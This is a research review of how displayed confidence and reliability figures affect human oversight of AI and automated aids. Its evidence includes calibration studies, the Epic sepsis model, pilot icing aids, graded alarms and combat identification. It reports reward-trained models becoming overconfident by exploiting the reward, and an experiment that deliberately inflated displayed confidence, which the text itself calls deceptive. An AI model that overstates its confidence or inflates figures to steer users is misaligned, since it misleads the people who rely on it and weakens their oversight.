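Limited time may matter most in practice, because scores can help people decide what to check when they can't check everything. Students in the vehicle task had 25 seconds for each mission, used about 11 on average and had nothing else to do, so they could check every recommendation. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest this is why their result differs from some studies of graded alarms, in which people had a second task.

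Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them right, and the overseer has time to check only 20 thoroughly enough to find any error. Twenty recommendations have confidence scores of 60% and the other 80 have scores of 97.5%. If the scores are calibrated, the low-scored group contains eight errors and the high-scored group two. By checking the low-scored group, the overseer finds eight of the ten errors. Checking 20 recommendations at random would find two on average.

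However, the overseer will never catch the two errors with high scores, whereas random checks would catch each of them one time in five. Students in the vehicle task also missed more errors when the Recommender was "highly confident", even though they had time to look. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that overall accuracy, which many experiments measure, does not reflect the harm from rare but very serious mistakes. If the two errors with high scores are the ones that could kill someone, finding the other eight may be worse than finding two of the ten at random.

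## What happens when the displayed figure is wrong?

People tend to accept more wrong recommendations when the displayed figure is too high and reject more right ones when it is too low. They rarely notice the error by themselves. Many experiments on confidence scores use roughly accurate scores, but the figures in real systems can be wrong in several ways.

### Why figures go wrong

A system may be overconfident because of how its developers trained it. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a 2026 analysis by Xie and colleagues, which found that language models tend towards calibrated confidence if they learn by imitating examples. Models that learn by earning rewards become overconfident because they exploit the reward.

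A stated accuracy can be too high because the test was easier than the real work. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave AI agents from six companies 41 questions about finance and insurance documents. The agents answered 83% to 89% correctly when the folder contained only the relevant documents. When they had to find those documents among irrelevant ones, every agent scored lower, by 4 to 18 percentage points. Sánchez warns that several of the conclusions depend on how the grading program matched answers.

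A figure that was right at release can also become wrong if the developer updates the system or the cases change. This may have happened with a hospital sepsis alarm at the start of the covid pandemic.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of how far confidence scores are from the truth is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a system's recommendations into bands by confidence score. For each band, they find the gap between the average score and the share of recommendations that were right, ignoring its direction. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more recommendations:

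ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

Here n_b is the number of recommendations in band b, and N is the total. A made-up system with two bands shows how it works:

| Confidence score | Recommendations | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 15 points |
| 60% | 40 | 26 | 65% | 5 points |

The system is overconfident by 15 percentage points in the band that holds 60% of cases and underconfident by 5 points in the band that holds the other 40%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points, or 0.11. Its average score of 78% exceeds its accuracy of 71% by only 7 points, because the errors in the two bands partly cancel when averaged.

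A system can have an ECE of zero and still give no help in finding its errors, or have a high ECE and still help. In August 2026, for *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. It also gave a probability for each. The researchers removed 13 problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated. On the other 87, the model's average probability was 62%, but it solved only nine (10%), giving an ECE of 0.513.

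Yet the probabilities contained useful information. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it had given at least 75%, and only five of the other 70. The probabilities could therefore help a mathematician decide which problem to try first, although taking them literally would be badly misleading. With only nine successes, this is a rough estimate. The model also chose its own problems, which probably exaggerated its overconfidence, because it would tend to choose problems that it thought were easier than they are. It made these forecasts before starting work, so its confidence in a finished answer might be better calibrated.

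### Do people notice?

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested what people do when an AI's confidence scores are too high or too low on average. In each of two experiments, 126 people judged whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered, saw an AI's answer and confidence score, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time, and people working alone were right about 65% of the time. The AI's confidence averaged 60% for a third of the participants, 70% for another third and 80% for the rest.

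Everyone practised on ten photographs and then judged 30 more. In the first experiment, people received no feedback. After practising, they said whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Only 29% of those with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one answered correctly, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. Most people thought the AI's confidence was about right.

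These people had almost no way of knowing that the displayed figure was wrong. Even if they had seen the correct answers, they could have learned little from ten cases, because an AI that is right 80% of the time gets seven or fewer out of ten right in about a third of batches that size.

In the second experiment, new participants read beforehand whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also learned whether each of their practice answers was right, and then saw the AI's overall practice score. The table shows the results for the 30 photographs after practice in both experiments.

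| AI's average confidence | Disclosure and feedback | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy from using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | no | 30% | 83% | 6.5 points |
| 70% | no | 28% | 73% | 11.9 points |
| 80% | no | 41% | 73% | 7.2 points |
| 60% | yes | 32% | 80% | 7.0 points |
| 70% | yes | 29% | 73% | 12.5 points |
| 80% | yes | 32% | 80% | 8.0 points |

The disuse figures appear to count every time the AI was right and the person didn't switch to its answer, including when the person had already given that answer. A figure of 73% therefore doesn't mean that people rejected 73% of the right advice. People were right about 65% of the time alone, so disuse would have been roughly 65% even if they had accepted all the right advice. If their first answers were also about 65% accurate on the photographs that the AI got right, people without help rejected a little under a quarter of the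 right advice that contradicted them when the AI was calibrated, and about half when it was underconfident.

Overconfidence raised misuse from 28% to 41% but left disuse at 73%. People switched to the AI's answer more often, but nearly all the extra switches were to wrong answers.

With disclosure and feedback, about 75% of people recognised that the AI was underconfident or overconfident. The rest did not, even though the instructions had told them. Among people with the overconfident AI, misuse fell from 41% to 32%, but disuse rose from 73% to 80%, and the overall gain in accuracy did not change detectably. Disclosure and feedback made no detectable difference to how people used the underconfident AI.

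People who learned that the AI's confidence was wrong also trusted its answers less, although the answers were as accurate as before. The wording may be part of the reason. The warning about overconfidence gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Someone who subtracted 20 points from the AI's average confidence of 80% would conclude that it was right 60% of the time, slightly less often than they were.

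A more precise warning might have worked better, but Li and colleagues did not test one. They conclude that developers should correct the scores themselves. If a developer knows that a system's scores are ten points too high, lowering them is easier than asking every overseer to subtract ten points.

### When high confidence goes with wrong answers

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found a larger difference. They asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After giving a first answer, people saw an AI's suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence. The AI was right on ten of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had solved only about 26% of them.

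The researchers called a suggestion calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated if it was right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Eight suggestions were calibrated, seven were miscalibrated and five had medium confidence. People's accuracy rose after they saw the AI's suggestion, by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by two on the miscalibrated ones. The study's measure of automation bias was about three times as high on the miscalibrated puzzles as on the calibrated ones, and its measure of people's tendency to reject right advice was almost 12 times as high.

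However, calibration is a property of many cases together, so a single suggestion can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. If a forecaster gives a 90% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been good, since one in ten such days should be dry. Even a perfectly calibrated system will sometimes be wrong with high confidence and right with low confidence, and all those cases would count as miscalibrated under this study's definition.

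The experiment therefore shows that people follow confidence labels, which helps them when the label leads them to the right answer and hurts them when it doesn't. It doesn't show how much they would gain from a better-calibrated system. Fregosi and colleagues themselves link their question to how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

The size of the difference is also uncertain. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so the miscalibrated puzzles may have been harder.

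Confidence scores that sometimes mislead can still be better than none. In *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025), 272 people predicted whether Californians earned more than $80,000 a year, most of them with help from an AI that was right on 32 of 40 cases. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI was overconfident on half of its eight errors. People who saw its confidence still got better at telling when to trust it. But they learned after every case whether they had been right, which overseers in real jobs often can't do.

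### Can a wrong score improve decisions?

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that making an AI look more confident than it is can sometimes help. People in their experiments judged which period a painting came from, which US city a photograph showed, whether an online comment was sarcastic, or how much someone earned. They marked their answer and confidence on a sliding scale, saw the advice on the same scale, and could then move their marker. The advice was actually the average answer of earlier participants rather than an AI's output. It was fairly well calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.074.

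Participants ignored the advice about half of the time. The researchers used these data to build a computer model of how people respond to advice, and then searched for the change in displayed confidence that would most improve people's final answers. If A is the natural logarithm of the odds that the recommended answer is right, the altered display shows

1 / (1 + e^−(αA + β))

The parameters α and β affect the displayed confidence but never the recommended answer. With α = 1 and β = 0, the display shows the AI's actual confidence. With α = 1 and β = 1, 50% confidence appears as 73%, 60% as 80%, and 80% as 92%.

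The researchers tested the inflated scores on about 50 new participants per task. In the United States, accuracy improved more with the inflated scores than with honest ones on nearly all tasks. In Britain, where they tested only the painting and city tasks, final accuracy was 5.2 percentage points higher with the inflated scores. The improvement was also statistically clear when they combined the data from the two countries.

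The apparent contradiction with Li and colleagues can be explained by how much more accurate the advice was than the people receiving it. Without advice, people were right about 64% of the paintings and 71% of the cities, while the advice was right about 90% and 87%, so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped. The benefit was smaller for sarcasm and income, where the advice was right 78% of the time. In Li and colleagues' city task, the AI was only about five points more accurate than people were, so following it more often could do little to improve their accuracy.

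Fregosi and colleagues present their results as a warning against inflating scores, but their puzzle experiment didn't change the scores in the same way as the study by Vodrahalli and colleagues. Vodrahalli and colleagues raised every score while keeping the order the same, so the advice with the highest confidence was still the most likely to be right. In the puzzle experiment, many of the labels showed high confidence in wrong advice or low confidence in right advice.

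Inflated scores also make wrong advice more persuasive, which could do more harm than good if accepting a wrong recommendation is far more harmful than rejecting a right one. People may also stop believing the scores once they discover the inflation, as Li and colleagues' participants did when they learned that their AI was overconfident. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts or study how people adapt over time.

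The method is also deceptive. Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that it can mislead users and say it isn't suitable for practical use. Li and colleagues add that a company could use the same method to push people into choices that benefit the company. Telling people honestly how much more accurate the AI is than they are might have a similar benefit, although neither study compared the two approaches.

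### Confidence in language models' answers

Language models often express confidence only through their choice of words, and people find it hard to judge from these words how likely an answer is to be right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people read models' ordinary explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Their estimates were much less well calibrated than the models' internal probabilities, and on multiple-choice questions they mostly overestimated the models' accuracy. The explanations left out useful information about uncertainty that the internal probabilities contained.

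*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that models used confident wording for wrong answers in French, German, Japanese and Mandarin as well as English. People rely on such wording more in some languages than in others, so a phrase that makes readers cautious in one language may not in another.

An obvious remedy is to ask the model to state its confidence, but these figures vary widely in quality. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models were generally more accurate when their stated confidence was higher. But their confidence was too high on some tasks, such as logical reasoning, and didn't fall enough when questions got harder. The figures were often crude. Multiples of five made up 91% of the figures from models without step-by-step reasoning and 61% of those from reasoning models, whose confidence also followed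 accuracy more closely.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* reports worse results for six leading models. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether an answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. The task, identifying a teenager's writing, was unusual, so the models may have had little basis for estimating whether their answers were right.

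*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model's confidence figures weren't the best calibrated. Newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones, either. However, two models beat the study's human tester on a measure that combines accuracy and calibration.

The same number can also mean different things from different models. In a quiz about charts and tables, Sánchez compared models' average stated confidence with their accuracy:

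| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 97% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 84% |
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | 89% | 97% |

An overseer who had learned to trust "98%" from the first model would trust the second too much, and might needlessly override the third.

Training can improve a model's confidence figures. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) rewarded a model for justified confidence and penalised confident errors, which reduced such errors without making its reasoning less accurate. But better calibration doesn't necessarily help a model pick out its own mistakes. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulated a model that got 25% of its answers wrong and distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as published methods typically do. Cutting its error rate to 5% by withholding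 its least confident answers would also mean withholding 52% of its right answers.

Some ways of displaying uncertainty can also backfire. In a large experiment reported in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more often, without making them better at finding its errors. Marking uncertainty on the relationships between pieces of information made people less likely to click links or search the web to check the answer. They may have treated the markings as a substitute for checking.

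### The Epic sepsis model

One widely used hospital system performed much worse in outside tests than its developer had reported. Epic Systems, a US company that makes medical records software, released a model in 2018 to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital sets.

Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) examined 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. The model sent alerts for 18% of hospitalized patients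 but missed 67% of those with sepsis. After an alert, a patient had a 12% chance of developing sepsis during the rest of the stay.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes most of the gap between claimed and measured accuracy to how Epic defined success. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and counted it as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of US health agencies and ignored any alert that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

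Later studies confirmed that the first version did poorly. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65, ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. Epic's models for predicting readmission and death also performed worse than the company reported, but its model for predicting patient deterioration came close, with an AUC of 0.79 against Epic's 0.80. These studies measured the models' accuracy, so they can't show whether Epic's figures made clinicians less willing to dismiss alerts.

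*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after the hospitals' first covid cases, and found that the share of patients with an alert from the sepsis model each day rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. The researchers didn't measure the model's accuracy. Some of the rise probably happened because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average.

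Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 and reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86. This time, outside results were similar or better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organizations still used the old one.

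Most alerts were still wrong, despite the good AUC. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients with an alert developed sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a score of 30 would have triggered an alert at the first but not the second. The study also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis patients at each site, because the model can't make reliable predictions in the first hour without a blood test.

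The figure also depends on what researchers count. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version on 31,951 hospitalizations near Boston, without adjusting it to local patients. The AUC was 0.86 when the researchers used only each patient's highest score, which for patients who developed sepsis came from the eight hours before it began. It was 0.62 when they checked hour by hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. The first method gave six false alerts for every true one, and the second gave 24. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours, which hospitals often do to spare their staff, reduced the hour-by-hour AUC to 0.53, because an early false alert could silence a later correct one.

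## What have studies of pilots and alarm systems found?

Studies of pilots provide some of the best evidence that a confidence display can help people choose which advice to override. In a 2006 simulator study, pilots had fewer stalls when they could watch an aid's confidence change than when they knew only its overall reliability. Results have been more mixed in studies of alarms that show how probable an event is.

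### Wrong advice about ice

Ice can make an aircraft's wings or tailplane stall, and the recoveries are nearly opposite, so using the wrong one can make things worse. Pilots normally recover from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power, and from a tailplane stall by raising the nose and retracting the flaps. It is also hard to tell where the ice is. In a survey by researchers developing an icing aid, 93% of the 386 regional airline pilots who replied said they mainly detected ice by looking for it, but pilots often can't see the tailplane.

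Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested an aid for handling in-flight icing with 27 commercial pilots, who each flew 20 simulated landing approaches. Ice formed on the wings in eight approaches, on the tailplane in eight and not at all in four. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended what to do. The displayed information was right 70% of the time.

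Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots without one when the information was right, but worse when it was wrong. The harm was greatest with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. A pilot who is shown only where the ice is must work out a response, and may notice while doing so that the diagnosis doesn't fit. A command lets the pilot skip that step. The researchers concluded that commands may still be better in an emergency such as a stall, when a pilot has to act at once.

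An aid that is right 70% of the time helps on average only if wrong advice does less than about 2.3 times as much harm as right advice does good (0.7 ÷ 0.3). Sarter and Schroeder varied whether the advice was right, but not any displayed reliability figure. Their experiment shows why pilots need to know when to override an aid, but it did not test whether a display can help them know this.

### A display that tracked the aid's confidence

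*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports an experiment in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. All had an icing aid based on a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. Half of the pilots knew only that the aid was 70% reliable overall. The other half saw a continually updated graph of the aid's confidence.

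The pilots with the graph had significantly fewer icing-related stalls and made about half as many errors in handling the ice. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

These pilots were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't have the effect they wanted. Most of the experiments in earlier sections could not have found this, because each case ended when people gave their answer. An aircraft reacts to the controls within seconds, and a pilot who knows that the aid was unsure has a reason to treat the first response as provisional and watch what happens.

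The graph may have worked partly because pilots could reject all low-confidence advice, which, as Tatasciore and colleagues noted, was right only 25% of the time. Suppose that 20 of every 100 recommendations have low confidence, and that five of those 20 and 65 of the other 80 are right. A pilot who follows every recommendation is right 70 times. If the ice must be on either the wings or the tailplane, a pilot who does the opposite whenever confidence is low is right 80 times, even with no skill at judging where the ice is.

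McGuirl and Sarter also used the word "confidence" in an unusual way. As Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022) point out in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, it meant how closely the current case matched the network's training data. An ordinary confidence score can be high even when a system faces conditions unlike any in its training data. McGuirl and Sarter's measure warns the pilot about those conditions, so their result may not carry over to ordinary scores.

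It's also unclear whether the graph distracted the pilots. They had to watch for an equipment failure, which happened once per session, and every pilot in both groups missed it. The test was therefore too hard to show whether the graph made pilots more likely to miss the failure.

### Why people start ignoring alarms

People can override an alarm by not responding to it, and they do this more often when many alarms are false. Designers usually make alarms sensitive because a missed danger seems worse than a false alarm. But when danger is rare, most of the alarms from a sensitive system may be false, as they were with the airport scanner.

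In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots do a joystick task that stood in for flying while they watched a display of nearby aircraft. An alert warned of aircraft that would come within three miles. The more sensitive version of the alert caught 42 of 46 such aircraft and gave false alarms for 16 of 34 harmless ones, so 72% of its alerts were true.

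More than half of the aircraft in that experiment were on a conflicting course, which would be extremely unusual in real airspace. The table shows how the same detector would perform if only 1% of aircraft were on a conflicting course.

| | Conflicts | Harmless aircraft | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the experiment (80 aircraft) | 42 alerts for 46 | 16 alerts for 34 | 72% |
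| With 1% conflicts (1,000 aircraft) | about 9 alerts for 10 | about 466 alerts for 990 | 2% |

A pilot with the second system would look away from flying about 50 times for every real conflict. After many false alerts, the pilot has good reason to expect the next one to be false too, and may respond late or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect. Even though each alert is probably false, the pilot should still check every one under the threshold rule if missing a conflict is more than about 50 times as bad as a needless look, which it surely is when the aircraft might collide.

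According to a 1999 analysis from the US Federal Aviation Administration, cited by Wickens and Colcombe, well over half of the alerts from some real air traffic control systems may be false.

False alarms did little harm in Wickens and Colcombe's own experiments, though. Twelve students used the sensitive alert, and another 12 used one that gave equal numbers of false alarms and misses. Both alerts were right about 75% of the time. Students with the sensitive alert responded up to a second later in some conditions, but they were much better at telling conflicts from harmless aircraft (d′ of 3.38 against 1.89). Their joystick errors were also about 11% smaller. An alert that rarely misses anything lets a pilot concentrate on flying while it is silent. Wickens and Colcombe couldn't fully explain the gain in discrimination, and they warn against assuming it would hold in systems where most alerts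 are false.

The students knew that the alert could make both kinds of mistake, but Wickens and Colcombe don't mention giving them a success rate. The experiments therefore compare types of error rather than displayed figures.

### Alarms that show how likely the danger is

One response to the cry-wolf effect is a graded or "likelihood" alarm, which might show red for a probable danger and yellow for a possible one. The color is a coarse confidence score. Designers hope people will act on the red alarms even if they ignore many of the yellow ones.

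*Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* (Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, 2014) compared three alarm systems in a simulated chemical plant with 44 master's students. The students calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system flagged containers that might be faulty. They had five seconds to decide whether to repair each flagged container and could not inspect it. Of the 100 containers, 30 were faulty. All three systems had the same underlying accuracy and flagged the same number of containers, differing only in how finely they graded the flags. After a practice round, the students learned what share of each kind of flag was correct.

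| System | Flag | Number of flags | Share true | Flags that students acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three-stage | red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four-stage | red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with three stages (counting the green "ok" signal) than with the simple alarm, and fewer still with four. The improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The researchers detected no reduction in missed faults, which they consider the more serious error.

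Students in a study by Wiczorek and colleagues ignored 30 of the 68 simple alarms, which the paper describes as the cry-wolf effect. If anything, the students acted too often. They lost two points for either a needless repair or a missed fault, and 43% of the alarms were true, so the best policy was to ignore them all. That would have missed 29 flagged faults, whereas acting on every alarm would have meant 39 needless repairs. People tend to respond to roughly the share of alarms that they believe are true, and telling the students the exact percentage didn't stop them from doing this.

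The benefit of the fourth stage is similarly odd, because a perfect decision-maker would have scored the same with three stages as with four. An amber flag was right half of the time, so repairing and ignoring were equally good. The extra stage probably helped because it led students to ignore the least reliable flags. Wiczorek and colleagues also suspect this, and suggest that a simple alarm with a higher threshold might have worked just as well.

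Leaving yellow flags alone would be risky in a plant where faults are dangerous, because about half of all the faulty containers in the three-stage system had yellow flags. If a missed fault were four times as bad as a needless repair, students should have acted on every yellow flag, but they acted on fewer than a quarter.

Wiczorek and colleagues summarize an earlier experiment with a similar pattern. People acted on about 70% of simple alarms. When the alarms were graded, they acted on 99% of red alarms and 31% of yellow ones. The graded alarms also improved performance on the other task in that experiment, but not in the later one.

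Results are less encouraging where people can check the alarms themselves. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots could look at the traffic, and a three-level alert did not generally help them detect conflicts. In the first of two experiments, it also made their joystick errors about 7% larger. Only about half of the middle-level alerts signalled real conflicts, so pilots had to look anyway. In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey let people consult further information about an alarm, and found that graded alarms had no advantage when that information became harder to consult. This is surprising, since grades ought to be most useful when people have to choose which alarms to check.

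Confidence ratings can also lead people to err in the direction the ratings suggest. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), Spain and Bliss found that students searching radar images reported more targets that weren't there when an aid gave a higher confidence rating. But targets were more common in those images, so it was reasonable for the students to report them more readily.

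A recent experiment even found a disadvantage to graded alarms. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, had 18 students look for weapons and blades in X-ray images of subway passengers' bags. They knew from the start whether their aid was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. At 90%, the students discriminated better with a simple alarm than with a graded one. With the graded alarm, their d′ (a measure of discrimination) was 1.87, against 2.56 for the aid alone, so they would have done better by accepting all its answers. Zhou concludes that designers should match the type of alarm to the aid's reliability, but each reliability level had only six students. The stated and actual reliability also rose together, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the figure from the effect of better advice.

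### Army aviators and automation they could switch on

In the US Army report *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied 17 military aviators with an average of nearly 2,200 flight hours. In four trials of about five minutes each, the aviators performed four computer tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications. They could hand any task to automation or take it back at any time. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

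The aviators used the automation about equally at both levels. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both levels good enough. This may be right, because scores rose as aviators used the automation more, and someone doing four tasks at once may gain from help that is often imperfect. However, Wickens and Colcombe cite research suggesting that people often keep depending on automation that is less than about 75% reliable, even when they would do better to ignore it.

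The aviators may not have noticed the difference in reliability. Ranes and colleagues describe training them in the tasks and the automation's controls, but do not mention telling them how reliable it was. The researchers also lowered reliability by making the automation slower and less precise, which is harder to spot than a plainly wrong recommendation. So the experiment tested the effect of actual reliability over a few busy minutes, not the effect of a displayed figure. With only 17 people, it could have missed a modest effect.

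Aviators' use of the automation varied with the task and their workload. They switched it on without a prompt in 59 of 68 trials for resource management and 51 of 68 for tracking, but in only about 25 of 68 for each of the other two tasks. They accepted more of the system's prompts to use automation when their workload was higher. Their ratings of how much they trusted the automation predicted neither unprompted use nor acceptance of prompts.

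### What simulators leave out

Simulators let researchers safely give pilots wrong advice about a stall, but the pilots know they aren't in danger. Simpler simulations also make the work less realistic. Wickens and Colcombe acknowledge that their joystick task probably demanded more visual attention than real flying, and that their traffic display was larger than some cockpits would have. Ranes and colleagues say that their four tasks don't reproduce the complexity of real operations.

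The most important difference between the experiment and real flying may be how often things go wrong. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots met ice on 16 of 20 approaches, so they were ready for it and had many chances to discover that the aid made mistakes. On a real flight, an emergency might come after years without one, when a pilot is slower to suspect a problem with either the aircraft or the aid. A pilot who meets severe icing once in a career would also have no experience of the aid's errors to weigh against the number on the display.

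## What have military studies found?

In military experiments, people have used an identification aid more appropriately when they knew how reliable it was. But people have also accepted more wrong advice when the stated reliability was high. Most of these experiments used students, and the few that used serving personnel didn't vary a displayed success rate.

### Why "unknown" doesn't mean "enemy"

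Soldiers sometimes shoot at their own side because they can't tell who a distant figure is. Rifle-mounted devices have been developed to help. As Bryant (2009) explains in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a report on Canadian defence research, the device sends a laser signal to the target, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the target is "unknown" and could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder has failed.

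The share of unknown targets who are enemies depends on who is in the area. The table shows three made-up areas with 100 people each. In all three, the device gets a reply from 80% of friends.

| People in the area | Friends who reply | Unknown targets | Share of unknown targets who are enemies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 friends, 50 enemies | 40 | 60 | 83% |
| 80 friends, 20 enemies | 64 | 36 | 56% |
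| 50 friends, 20 enemies, 30 civilians | 40 | 60 | 33% |

Suppose that shooting a friend or a civilian is four times as bad as letting an enemy go. Under the threshold rule, a soldier with no other evidence should shoot an unknown target only if it is more than 80% likely to be an enemy. That is true only in the first area. An overall success rate would not show this, because in the second area a soldier who treated every unknown target as an enemy would classify 84 of the 100 people correctly, even though 44% of the people they shot at would be friends.

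People may assume the worst about someone they can't identify. Scimex's *Unidentified bystanders in warzones are seen as guilty until proven innocent* (2024) describes a study in which about a quarter of Americans supported a military strike that would kill a civilian, but 53% supported it when the bystander was "unidentified". The participants were members of the public, so soldiers bound by rules of engagement might respond differently.

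### Telling people how reliable the aid is

Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System*, tested whether people interpret such a system better when they know how reliable it is. Twenty-four people decided whether to shoot at figures in a combat simulation, with and without the system. Its reliability varied during the experiment, and only half of the participants knew how reliable it was.

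The researchers measured reliance with signal detection theory. They can calculate the best criterion for shooting if they know how common enemies are, how reliable the aid is and how serious each kind of mistake is. A person relies on the aid too much if they shoot at unknown targets more readily than this criterion justifies, and too little if they shoot less readily.

Participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted their criterion more appropriately than those who didn't. According to Bryant's summary, participants had difficulty estimating the reliability on their own. Those who thought the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more. However, participants' beliefs about the aid's reliability were not closely related to how much they relied on it.

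This is some of the clearest evidence that a stated figure can improve how people use an aid. However, the figure worked by changing their criterion for shooting, and a soldier who becomes more reluctant to shoot at unknown targets will hit fewer friendly troops but let more enemies escape.

The figure's format may also matter. In a later experiment from the same project, people were better at telling friends from enemies when the display showed the aid's reliability as a graphic that faded as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the display combined its reliability with its identification of the target instead of showing them separately. A symbol that people can read at a glance may leave them more time to look at the target.

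Justin Hollands, one of the researchers who studied an automatic target detector, told Motherboard in *Can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot* that participants who knew about the detector's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. They still found targets much better with the detector than without it, whichever way it was biased.

Warning people about a specific fault may have no effect. Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, gave 24 people a simulated handheld map that showed where friendly soldiers were. Participants shot at more friendly soldiers when the map lagged by ten seconds, and knowing about the delay made no difference. Someone who knows that a map is ten seconds old still doesn't know where the soldiers are now. Participants could have become more cautious,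 but they leaned strongly towards shooting with or without the warning.

The instructions may have contributed to this. In pilot studies, people worried so much about shooting friendly forces that they were too cautious for the study. Bryant and Smith therefore told participants in their first experiment that enemies were planning to attack an orphanage and had to be stopped. A story like this changes how bad each mistake seems, so it can affect how often people shoot as much as a reliability figure can.

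### Looking for camouflaged soldiers

In *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems* (2001), Dzindolet and colleagues studied a simpler task. They showed 91 college students 226 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army base in Oklahoma, and asked whether each slide contained a camouflaged soldier. Some students worked alone, and others had an aid that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time.

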